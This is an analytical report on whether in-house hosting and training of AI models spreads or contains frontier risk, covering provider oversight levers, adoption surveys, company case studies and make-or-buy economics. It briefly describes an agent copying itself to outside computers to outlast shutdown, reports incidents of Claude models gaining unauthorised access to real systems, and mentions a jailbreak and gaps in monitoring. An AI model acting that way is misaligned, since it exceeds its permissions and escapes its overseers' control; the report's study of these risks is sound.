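# Does widespread in-house AI model training and hosting spread frontier risk or contain it?

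## What does it mean to bring AI in-house, and what could it change?

An organisation brings AI in-house when it runs a model on machines it owns or rents, trains an existing model further, or builds a new one from scratch. The usual alternative is to buy access from a provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that runs the model on machines it controls. Banks, hospitals, law firms and government departments often hesitate to do this because their requests can contain information they are not allowed to send elsewhere.

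Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model and change it. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, but anyone can download the weights of open-weight models such as Llama 4, from Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of their developers publish neither the training code nor the data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to write.

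An organisation that holds a model's weights can run the model without anyone's permission. This worries people who study the most serious risks of AI, because if outsiders can't read the requests or switch the model off, they can't stop a user from getting its help with a weapon.

### The ladder from buying to building

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a developer's options as a gradient from keeping a model entirely private to publishing everything about it. A customer has a similar range of options, with five levels.

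The lowest level is a hosted API, where the customer's software sends a request to the provider's servers and gets an answer back. The customer never has a copy of the model.

The next option is a closed model that runs in the customer's own cloud account or data centre. On 2 December, Amazon announced that customers could for the first time run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). The customer supplies the space and power, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, installs and runs the machines. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) names the Turkish bank Akbank as an early adopter, for customer support and risk management. OpenAI's models are coming to the same product, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands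 on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

None of this gives customers control of the model, and they are still buying from a provider, however close the machines are. Only AWS staff may operate the equipment, and customers manage their use of it through one of the company's ordinary cloud regions. Google sells a more isolated version. Sambi (2026), a Google vice-president, announced in April that the company was bringing its Gemini models to hardware on customers' premises, which it also offers in an "air-gapped" form with no outside connection.

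In-house use begins with self-hosting, in which an organisation downloads an open-weight model and runs it on computers it owns or rents. Using an open-weight model is not always in-house use. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, for example, but AWS also sells hosted access to it, and a customer who uses that service is still buying from a provider.

An organisation can then post-train the model, which means training it further on its own examples, such as legal drafts or medical notes, to change its skills or behaviour. Some providers also let customers do this to closed models through the API. According to *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023), a provider can filter the training data and check what the customer is trying to teach the model, whereas nobody can impose such limits on a downloaded copy.

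The fullest form of bringing AI in-house is pretraining a model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can afford to do this at the frontier, though a small model for a narrow job costs far less.

### Five levers

The idea that hosting is itself a safety measure goes back at least to Shevlane (2022), who argued in *Structured access* that a developer who keeps a model on its own servers can control how people use it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list the powers that such a developer retains, from limiting the rate of requests to discontinuing the model, and point out that it loses every one of them over a copy that someone has downloaded. For comparing arrangements, five levers cover most of the ground:

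- **See:** inspect requests and answers, including patterns across many of them.
- **Refuse:** decline a harmful request, through refusals trained into the model or filters placed around it.
- **Cut off:** end a particular user's access.
- **Repair:** correct a fault in the copies that people are using.
- **Recall:** withdraw the model from everybody.

Anthropic used several of them within a month in the summer of 2026. When it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models, it required all prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days on every platform. It did so because some attacks become visible only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. On 12 June, three days after the launch, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users to comply with a US export-control directive, according to InfoQ's *Claude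 Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). The models were back by 1 July. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Fable 5 now had a new classifier, a program that screens for harmful use. In over 99% of cases, it blocked the technique that had prompted the directive.

That sequence could not have happened with published weights. A website can take down its copy of a model, which deters casual users, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on directly, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) points out. The recall also shows what customers dislike about the levers. It took the models away from every lawful user because one government wanted it, and most of the world's organisations do not answer to that government.

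| Arrangement | Who can see the use? | Who can refuse a request? | Who can cut off access? | Who can repair a fault? | Who can recall the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted API | The provider, within the limits of its contract | The provider | The provider | The provider, for all customers at once | The provider |
| Closed model in the customer's cloud account or data centre | The customer; in some arrangements also the cloud company's or developer's automated checks | The developer, through trained refusals; whoever runs the filters | The cloud company; on a disconnected site, only someone with physical access | The developer, through the cloud company; a disconnected site must wait for a delivery | The developer, through the cloud company; a disconnected site must cooperate |
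| Self-hosted open-weight model | The organisation | The organisation; the trained refusals stay until someone removes them | The organisation, for its own users | The developer can publish a fix, but the organisation decides whether to install it | Nobody; the organisation can delete only its own copy |
| Post-trained open-weight model | The organisation | The organisation, which may have strengthened or weakened the trained refusals | The organisation, for its own users | The organisation, which must redo its training if it adopts a newer base model | Nobody for the original; the organisation for its own version, if it never shared it |
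| Model pretrained from scratch | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation, while the weights stay private |

The entries for disconnected sites are inferred from the lack of a connection, and a contract could add duties that the hardware does not enforce. If an organisation runs a self-hosted model on rented machines, the machines' owner can also close its account, but the organisation can still take the weights elsewhere.

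Sight of how customers use a model is the lever that varies most from contract to contract. At launch, customers who used Fable 5 through Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers, had to let their data go to Anthropic, which one German user on Reddit called a deal breaker. The terms then changed, and under the rules in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, runs automated checks on it and may have its staff review what the checks flag. It shares none of the stored material with Anthropic. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged.

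Anthropic has gone further with the scheme described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse, and warnings go to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to read anything. This should work well against a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password, but it looks much weaker if the people who receive the warnings are misusing the model themselves.

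The lower half of the table shows the same weakness. An organisation that self-hosts can still log its users' requests, install filters and suspend accounts, and it may know its own staff better than any provider could. But only the organisation holds these controls, and it may use them carefully or not at all.

### Three routes to very large harm

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from highly capable models, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. It excludes most everyday problems with AI, such as a wrong answer to a customer.

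Misuse means that a person sets out to do harm and the model helps, for example by guiding someone with little scientific training through the steps of making a dangerous virus. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help of this kind. Seeing and refusing are the levers that affect misuse most directly.

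An accident is harm that nobody intends. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, might black out a region while trying to fix a fault in an electricity network. Smaller accidents already happen to providers. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. When a provider finds a flaw that could cause an accident, it can correct it for every customer, while anyone who builds on an open-weight model inherits its flaws and keeps them until they act to fix them.

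Loss of human control is the most disputed of the three. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. An example would be an agent that copies itself to outside computers and keeps running after its operators try to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report* classes this as a malfunction, together with ordinary unreliability. A discussion of oversight should treat it separately, because an accident usually ends once somebody notices and shuts the system down, and here shutdown no longer works. Early detection and a working shutdown mechanism therefore matter more than any later remedy, regardless of who controls them.

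### What would count as spreading the risk

In-house AI spreads frontier risk if more independent actors hold dangerous capabilities, or if a smaller share of the use of those capabilities is overseen. It contains the risk if fewer actors hold them or a larger share of their use is overseen. A customer of a hosted API can use a powerful model but doesn't hold it, because the provider can withdraw access.

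Moving AI in-house can raise some of these measures and lower others. Suppose a ministry has been using a closed model under a contract that forbids the provider to store anything. It then installs an open-weight model instead, and its own security team reviews every request. This adds one independent holder and increases oversight. It may also reduce capability, because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the gap was less than a year.

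To judge the effect of bringing AI in-house, we should compare it with the same staff doing the same work using a model bought from a provider. We should also account for the powerful weights already on the internet. If a developer publishes a model that can help build weapons, criminals can download it that day. A bank that later downloads the same model to read loan applications gives those criminals nothing new. The danger they pose comes from the developer's decision to publish the model, so it shouldn't be counted as a risk of the bank's decision to download it.

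Researchers use the term marginal risk for what a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it, and they usually apply it to the release of a model. The bank's decision adds only a few risks in this sense. Its employees, its AI agents and any intruder on its network now use a model that no provider monitors, and known flaws persist until the bank installs a fix. If the bank post-trains the model, it creates new weights that somebody could steal, and the new model may have skills or weaknesses that the original lacked. Pretraining is different because the weights would not exist without the organisation, so it cannot argue that they were available anyway.

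Moving AI in-house removes only the monitoring that a provider was doing, and providers do not monitor everything. Under the AWS terms, eligible business customers can use even Fable 5 with no stored records until 31 December 2026. A bank that leaves such a contract gives up less oversight than one whose provider was storing and checking its traffic. Some organisations could not lawfully have bought a hosted service at all. Their alternative may have been no AI, in which case self-hosting adds a new use of AI without removing any monitoring.

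The reasoning so far assumes that one organisation brings AI in-house while nothing else changes. That assumption is unreasonable when thousands do so together, because small additions to risk accumulate. Bengio and colleagues make this point about successive releases of open-weight models, and the same arithmetic applies when organisations successively leave their providers. If each of 10,000 organisations independently added a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year (a figure chosen only for illustration), together they would add about a one-in-a-hundred chance per year.

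If many organisations leave their providers, the conditions held fixed in the single comparison could also change. Heavy demand might lead developers to publish stronger weights than they otherwise would, in which case those weights would exist partly because organisations wanted to use them. Providers would see a smaller share of the world's requests, making it harder to trace an attack spread across many accounts. They would also earn less, so they might have less to spend both on safeguards and on building the next, more dangerous model.

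## How many organisations are doing this, and is distrust the reason?

Nobody has published a count of the organisations that run or train their own AI models. Surveys usually measure whether a company uses open-weight models or owns AI hardware, but a company can use open-weight models through a provider, and it may use the hardware for other work. The available figures suggest that most large companies still buy access to closed models, that start-ups are more likely to train open-weight models further, and that very few organisations outside the AI industry pretrain a general-purpose model.

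Cost seems to be the most common motive. Distrust probably grew after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models in June 2026, but the main surveys all predate that.

### What the surveys count

*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that open-weight models accounted for about 11% of US companies' spending on language models in November 2025, down from 19% a year earlier. Six months later, 79% of developers adding AI to their software used open-weight models and 71% used closed ones, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

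Both figures can be right. Open-weight models are cheap, so a company could give one of them half its work and still spend most of its budget on Claude. Mozilla's figure also includes anyone who uses an open-weight model at all, and half the developers used both open-weight and closed models.

Other surveys measure different things. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports which kind of model executives say they prefer. Deloitte asked about hardware. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* reports how many organisations use an open-source model.

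| Source | Sample and date | Main result | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | 495 US decision-makers at companies already using AI, November 2025 | Open-weight models' share of spending fell from 19% to 11% | Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 executives at very large companies, published January 2026; not a random sample | Over a third prefer closed models | Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has invested in OpenAI |
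| Deloitte | 515 US leaders at companies with revenue above $500 million, November and December 2025 | 64% have begun to deploy "AI factories" | Sells advice on AI infrastructure |
| McKinsey | Organisations in several industries, 2025 | 63% use an open-source AI model | Ran the survey with the Mozilla Foundation |
| Mozilla, developer survey | Developers around the world, May 2026 | 79% use open-weight models, 71% closed ones | Campaigns for open technology |
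| Mozilla, OpenRouter data | Requests sent through OpenRouter, August 2026 | Eight of the ten busiest models have open weights | OpenRouter sells access to models |

The OpenRouter data are the easiest to misread because they leave out companies that run models on their own machines. OpenRouter passes a customer's requests to a company that hosts the chosen model. In early August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most requests for 51 weeks, and seven of the eight open-weight models in the top ten were Chinese. This suggests that some customers are moving away from the big American developers. But all of those requests went to servers that the customers don't control, so these customers are still on the lowest level of the ladder from buying to building.

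Deloitte's 64% concerns equipment on companies' own premises, which is weak evidence of whose models they use. Deloitte defines an AI factory as computing power, networks and storage built for AI, together with the software to run it. It counted limited deployments as well as full-scale ones, and 88% of respondents expected to have one or the other by 2028. The same respondents used closed models more than any other kind. A manufacturer might use its own hardware to inspect photographs of parts and still send all its written work to OpenAI. Owning the hardware will reveal even less about whose model it runs now that Amazon is installing Claude in customers' data centres.

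Menlo's figure probably errs in the other direction, because Tully and colleagues based their market shares on companies' API use, which leaves out models that organisations download and run on their own servers. They plausibly attribute the fall to two causes: Meta had released no major Llama model since April 2025, and large companies were avoiding the Chinese alternatives, which made up only 1% of those companies' API use. Chinese open-weight models have improved a great deal in the year since then, and the share may have recovered.

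Mozilla's survey gives a rough upper limit on self-hosting among developers. It sampled 1,494 developers (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*). SlashData, the research firm that ran the survey, reports that 51% of those who used open-weight models had them in production, meaning in software that people were using. That is about 40% of all the developers surveyed. Some of them were certainly buying hosted access, so the share who self-host in production must be lower, possibly much lower.

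The survey also suggests why large companies stay with providers. The production rate for closed models rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, but for open-weight models it rises only from 53% to 57%. When developers were asked what made open models difficult, 27% named the cost of computing, 24% named maintenance, and only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla would presumably have preferred to report widespread use of open models, which is a reason to take this result seriously.

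Post-training is rarer still among large companies. Tully and colleagues call fine-tuning a niche practice, found mainly in the most advanced teams. Wang and colleagues report that large companies have been moving away from it, towards writing better prompts and sending different tasks to different models, while start-ups frequently deploy open-weight models they have fine-tuned. Both firms have invested in closed developers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two disinterested sources. Still, the difference is plausible, because a start-up that sells one product can justify the cost of training a model for it more easily than a retailer with fifty small uses for AI.

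The evidence on pretraining consists only of individual examples. Bloomberg trained a model for finance in 2022 and Walmart built one for retail in 2024, and Tully and colleagues attribute both to a time when companies expected to build most of their AI themselves. By late 2025, companies were buying 76% of their AI applications, up from 53% a year earlier. The rest were not necessarily in-house in the sense used here, since a company can build its own application on a hosted model. Apple could afford to train its own models, but it went to Google for them, as Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) points out.

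The organisations that do pretrain models tend to want something they cannot buy. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code. A broadcaster in New Zealand is developing speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Mozilla cites both as successes for openness, which they may be, but neither organisation was leaving a provider.

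### Why companies say they do it

An organisation might bring AI in-house for at least six reasons. It might want to save money, keep its data secret, comply with a law, or get better results on a narrow task. It might also fear that its provider will cut it off or start competing with it. Only those two fears are plainly distrust of the provider, although wanting secrecy often involves some distrust too.

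Cost and privacy are developers' top reasons for choosing models, according to Mozilla. McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI* reports that 60% of decision-makers in the firm's 2025 survey said open-source AI was cheaper to implement than similar proprietary tools. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) attributes the growing demand for open-weight models to companies that want cheaper AI they can customise. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has used Chinese open-weight models to keep its AI costs flat.

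Large companies may save less than this suggests. Executives told Wang and colleagues that the total costs of open and closed models, including everything needed to run them, were converging.

Privacy is harder to interpret. A hospital might keep patients' records on its own machines because it suspects OpenAI of misusing them or because the law requires it to, and it would tick "privacy" on a survey in either case. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads, so the law must be the reason for many organisations.

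Concern for privacy can also keep a company with its provider. In Mozilla's developer survey, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models. Some executives in the a16z survey gave data security as a reason to prefer closed models, which surprised Wang and colleagues. But a company with a small IT department may reasonably think that Google guards a server better than it could.

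The published results contain very little about the two fears that would count most clearly as distrust. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists the ability to own and control a system among the causes of adoption, but the Initiative promotes open source and doesn't measure how much this matters compared with cost. The best direct evidence suggests that companies' trust in model developers has grown. About 80% of the companies in the a16z survey were comfortable buying directly from model developers instead of through a cloud company, up from about 40% in March 2024.

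Surveys of this kind can't easily separate distrust from cost because both motives usually lead to the same choice. If an open-weight model is cheaper, a company that fears its provider and a company that wants to save money will both download it. A company that pays more to run its own model than a provider would charge for an equally good one is paying for independence, and the premium would show how much it values that independence. None of the published results identifies companies like this.

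The surveys are also too early to measure how organisations reacted to the event that did most to publicise the dangers of depending on a provider. SlashData ran the most recent one in May 2026, and the event happened in June.

### What gave customers reason to worry

Software companies had seen a year earlier that a model supplier could cut them off. Windsurf, a start-up, sold a coding tool that relied on Anthropic's models. In the first half of 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd" to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Brookings notes that Anthropic was also preparing to sell its own coding agent, Claude Code, to the customers Windsurf wanted. OpenAI's purchase then fell through.

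Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself that August, after OpenAI had compared GPT-5 with Claude during testing. In January 2026 it blocked Elon Musk's company xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor, another coding tool. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product. Google and OpenAI have narrower rules against developing competing models.

A hospital has little to fear from such terms because AI developers are not about to compete with it, but a software company is much more exposed. In February 2026 Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell specialised services to those professions, fell sharply. Economists call this kind of danger supplier hold-up, where a supplier can worsen the terms once a business depends on it.

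Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War, also known as the Department of Defense, use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and early in 2026 the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. People who worry about military AI may be glad that a provider could refuse, since that ability is what makes hosting by a provider a safety measure. But the same refusal could lead a defence ministry anywhere in the world to conclude that it needs its own weights, which it can use without asking.

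Then, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company withdrew the models from everybody to be sure of complying. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter arrived at 5.21pm and gave no details of the security concern.

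Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that the standard behind the order would stop almost every new release in the industry if the government applied it consistently.

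In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world. As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

The interruption was bearable because Anthropic's older models kept working and customers could turn to a competitor. Customers outside the United States were alarmed by who had ordered it and how quickly it took effect. A good contract with Anthropic would not have helped them, since Anthropic opposed the order but still obeyed it within hours.

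European politicians responded at once. Fortune (2026) reported that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said AI was now as essential as electricity and that others could unplug infrastructure they controlled. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. According to The Decoder, the European Commission said such measures must "not be discriminatory". The Decoder also reported that some European researchers wanted huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

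Hardly any of this was about running models in-house. Many of the reactions concerned Mistral, the French developer, which was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion. A ministry that switches from Anthropic to Mistral's hosted service gets a provider in a friendlier jurisdiction, but that provider can still see its requests and cut it off. When politicians talk about sovereignty, they mean which country the provider answers to. So even if the June order persuaded thousands of European organisations to leave American companies, it might not lead many of them to hold model weights themselves.

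At about the same time, Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, spent 20 minutes on CNBC attacking the leading AI developers. He said the developers charge too much, that chief executives had privately told him they were getting "no value" from the tools, and that the developers had not made clear how they would protect customers' intellectual property. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* treats the interview as a sign of a wider trend.

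Karp was not a neutral source. Palantir does not train frontier models, but it competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to be the platform through which companies and governments use AI, and it would gain if customers came to see the models as interchangeable. His evidence was private conversations with people he did not name. Most of the complaint was about price and value, and what Axios describes customers doing is mostly cutting their bills.

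### Three companies that trained their own

Cursor is the clearest case of a company that began developing its own model because it depended on its rivals. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Cursor's crossroads* that 67% of the Fortune 500 were using its coding tool by early 2026. The tool had become popular because of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Anthropic then launched Claude Code, which it could sell at prices Cursor could not reasonably match, because Cursor was in effect paying retail for models that Anthropic had at cost. Garfinkle describes Composer, the model Cursor has been developing since 2025, as the company's attempt to wean itself off other companies' models.

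Distrust and cost can't be cleanly separated here, since the price was a problem largely because the supplier was also a competitor. Cursor's staff may also have feared a sudden cut-off. The Executive Brief's *Michael Truell told Cursor to cancel meetings*, a second-hand account, reports that employees were already concerned after what had happened to Windsurf.

Cursor built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose this base after testing candidate models' coding knowledge and how cheaply it could run them. It first continued the pretraining with a large quantity of new data, most of it code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. The tasks took place in a close imitation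 of a real Cursor session, with the same tools.

Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, and 73.7 on a test of fixing software in several programming languages. Garfinkle reports that Composer beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on some benchmarks, and that Composer 2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but was very cheap for its ability. All of these models have since been overtaken, but in early 2026 a company with no frontier model of its own had come close to the leaders in one field by starting from free weights.

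Cursor did not advertise where those weights came from. It confirmed the connection to Kimi after users noticed references to it and asked, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). A Cursor vice-president said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model.

Composer made Cursor independent only briefly. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which by then included xAI, completed a $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Musk's companies had broken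 contracts before.

Composer was already well over half a year old when that notice came, so the notice cannot explain why Cursor built it, but it does suggest that the earlier worry was reasonable. Cursor's users could still reach OpenAI's models through their own accounts, but Cursor could no longer offer the models itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, not those a provider drops, so they do not cover this situation.

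Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, has more mixed motives. By mid-2025, general-purpose models were beating its earlier specialised legal model on Harvey's own test, according to Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat*. In 2026 it tried again with Tenet, a post-trained version of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. Harvey says the research aims to get leading legal performance from open-weight models and to let law firms build specialised models and "own their intelligence". The second aim is about control, but the announcement gives at least as much space to cost.

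The training set consisted of about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. Each contained a short request like one a law-firm partner might send, a file of documents and an expert-written marking scheme with an average of about 50 criteria. Another Kimi model marked the results. Harvey and its partner Fireworks AI used roughly 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months and trained a comparatively small set of additional weights instead of altering all of Kimi K3's. The project was substantial for a software company but very small compared with pretraining a frontier model.

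Tenet came second among the models tested on Harvey's benchmark. It fully completed almost twice as many unseen assignments as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points, which implies that it still completes only about a fifth of them. Missing a single criterion counts as failure. Harvey also trained another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to extract information from large sets of documents. The resulting model beat the strongest alternatives on accuracy and citations at about a tenth of the cost. Tenet is a research preview, and Harvey says it needs more computing power to bring the work into production.

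A company that builds on someone else's weights can still have obligations to that developer. Kimi K3's licence requires any business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million in a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* reports that Harvey's annualised revenue is above $350 million. Moonshot could sue a company that ignored this condition but, unlike Anthropic in the Windsurf case, could not switch the model off.

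Cursor and Harvey complicate any count of in-house AI because both are providers themselves. When a bank's programmers use Composer, their requests go to Cursor, which can inspect them, refuse them or close the account. The bank gains no control, and central monitoring continues, but responsibility for it passes from Anthropic, which has large teams looking for dangerous misuse, to Cursor, which has had much less reason to build such teams. Where start-ups account for most of the post-training, the more common change may be an increase in providers that each monitor a smaller share of the world's requests, rather than in organisations that nobody monitors.

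The investment firm Bridgewater built a model to help its analysts decide which news stories and reports are worth reading. General-purpose models, including versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT, averaged about 50% accuracy on six such tasks when given a plain description of each. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised that to the mid-70s. The firm wanted at least 80%, so it post-trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on examples labelled according to its investors' judgement.

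Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* reports that the firm's trained model reached 84.7% accuracy, against 78.2% for the best closed model in the comparison, at less than a thirteenth of the cost per task. The firm set the tasks and marked the answers itself, and the closed models had only instructions, with no training on the examples. That would be an unfair test of whether open-weight models are better than closed ones, but it seems a fair enough test of whether Bridgewater should have trained a model.

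Bridgewater gives accuracy and cost as its reasons. It trained the model through Tinker, a service from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, on hardware the start-up supplies. Thinking Machines Lab also published the results on its own site. A firm mainly worried about exposing its investors' judgement to an AI company would probably have bought its own hardware.

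## When do firms build for themselves, and does it last?

Bridgewater trained its own model on someone else's machines. Economists call choices like this make-or-buy decisions, and every company makes them, about payroll and canteens as well as software. The theory of when companies choose to make, which economists have often tested on car parts, suggests that most organisations will keep buying AI and that those that bring it in-house will do so for particular tasks. The history of older industries suggests that some of those will later go back to buying.

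### Why a company would make anything itself

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that managers, not prices, coordinate work inside a company. For example, a worker changes departments because a manager tells him to. Economists at the time usually described an economy in which prices coordinate everything.

His explanation was that using a market costs something. A buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each purchase. A long contract also commits the buyer before it knows exactly what it will want. An employer avoids much of this by making one contract with each employee, who agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. Companies therefore take on a task when organising it themselves costs less than buying it.

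Coase also noticed that governments can unintentionally encourage companies to make things themselves instead of buying them. A sales tax does this because it applies when a company buys something but not when it makes the same thing. A law that required AI providers to store and check every request, but didn't apply to companies that run their own models, would have the same effect.

Oliver Williamson, an American economist, later tried to work out which purchases are costly. He focused on investments that are worth much more inside one business relationship than outside it, a property he called asset specificity. He also assumed that people are sometimes opportunistic, meaning they break the spirit of an agreement when they gain from it, and that no contract can cover everything that might happen. A dishonest supplier of paper clips is only a nuisance because the buyer can go elsewhere,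 but a dishonest supplier is dangerous when the buyer has already spent money that it would lose by leaving.

Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, sort these investments into specialised machines, training useful with only one partner, capacity built for a single customer, and plants built next to each other. Timing can also matter if a late delivery would stop all the other work.

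For a customer of an AI provider, the investment is mostly know-how. A law firm might spend a year writing instructions that work well with Claude and teaching its lawyers to use them. Some of that work would be wasted if the firm switched to Gemini, but probably not most of it. A company whose product stops working whenever the model does is much more dependent on its provider.

### Hold-up, and an example that went wrong

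*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains the danger with an imaginary printing press. The press has fixed costs of $4,000 a day and operating costs of $1,500 a day. A publisher agrees to pay the owner $5,500 a day, so the owner breaks even.

Once the owner has installed the press, most of the fixed cost can't be recovered. Moving the press elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day, and the only other publisher who could use it where it stands would pay $3,500 for the service. The first publisher can now claim that business is bad and offer slightly more than $3,500. The owner will accept because every alternative is worse, and the publisher will have taken almost $2,000 a day that the owner was counting on.

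This is called hold-up. The press owner can also do it to the newspaper publisher. If the publisher has no other press available, it will lose an edition if this one stops, so the owner can invent a breakdown and ask for more money. A customer of an AI provider is usually in the publisher's position, because the provider has many other customers and the customer's software may work with only one model.

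Klein and colleagues considered two alternatives to buying the press. The parties can write a detailed contract and go to court over it, which is slow and expensive. Or the buyer can pay enough above cost that the supplier would lose more in future business than it could gain by cheating. Both become more expensive as the sum at stake grows, while the cost of managing one's own press stays about the same. So the more specialised the investment, the more likely one company is to own both sides.

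Ownership doesn't remove the problem entirely. If only one employee knows how to maintain the press, that employee can hold up the new owner. A company that trains its own model may similarly come to depend on three or four engineers whom OpenAI may be trying to hire.

The famous real example is General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which made the bodies for its cars. In 1919 GM agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years at cost plus 17.6%. Demand for closed cars then grew quickly, and by 1924 they made up more than 65% of GM's production. According to Klein and colleagues, GM came to think the price was far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to GM's. They wrote that GM found the relationship intolerable by 1924 and bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

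Textbooks repeated this story for two decades. Then Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, went through the records of an antitrust case and found that most of the story was wrong. GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919. Fisher opened eight new body plants between 1922 and 1925, each near a GM plant, and GM paid for at least one of them. The Fisher brothers, who were supposedly cheating GM, held some of its most senior positions, and one ran Cadillac.

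Other historians who re-examined the case agreed that there had been no hold-up. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, concluded that GM bought Fisher Body mainly because it feared that the Fisher brothers would leave. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found that the two companies had trusted each other. Defenders of the original account reply that Fisher could have threatened not to build in order to get better terms, even though it then built.

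The facts about the plants seem to refute the textbook version, but the companies did disagree about location. In late 1925 GM wanted Fisher to close its Detroit plant and build a new one in Flint, near GM's own factory. The Fisher brothers preferred to expand in Detroit, where they could also supply other carmakers. GM completed its purchase of Fisher in 1926, and the Flint plant opened that November. So a dispute over a specialised investment probably contributed to the merger, even though neither company was cheating the other.

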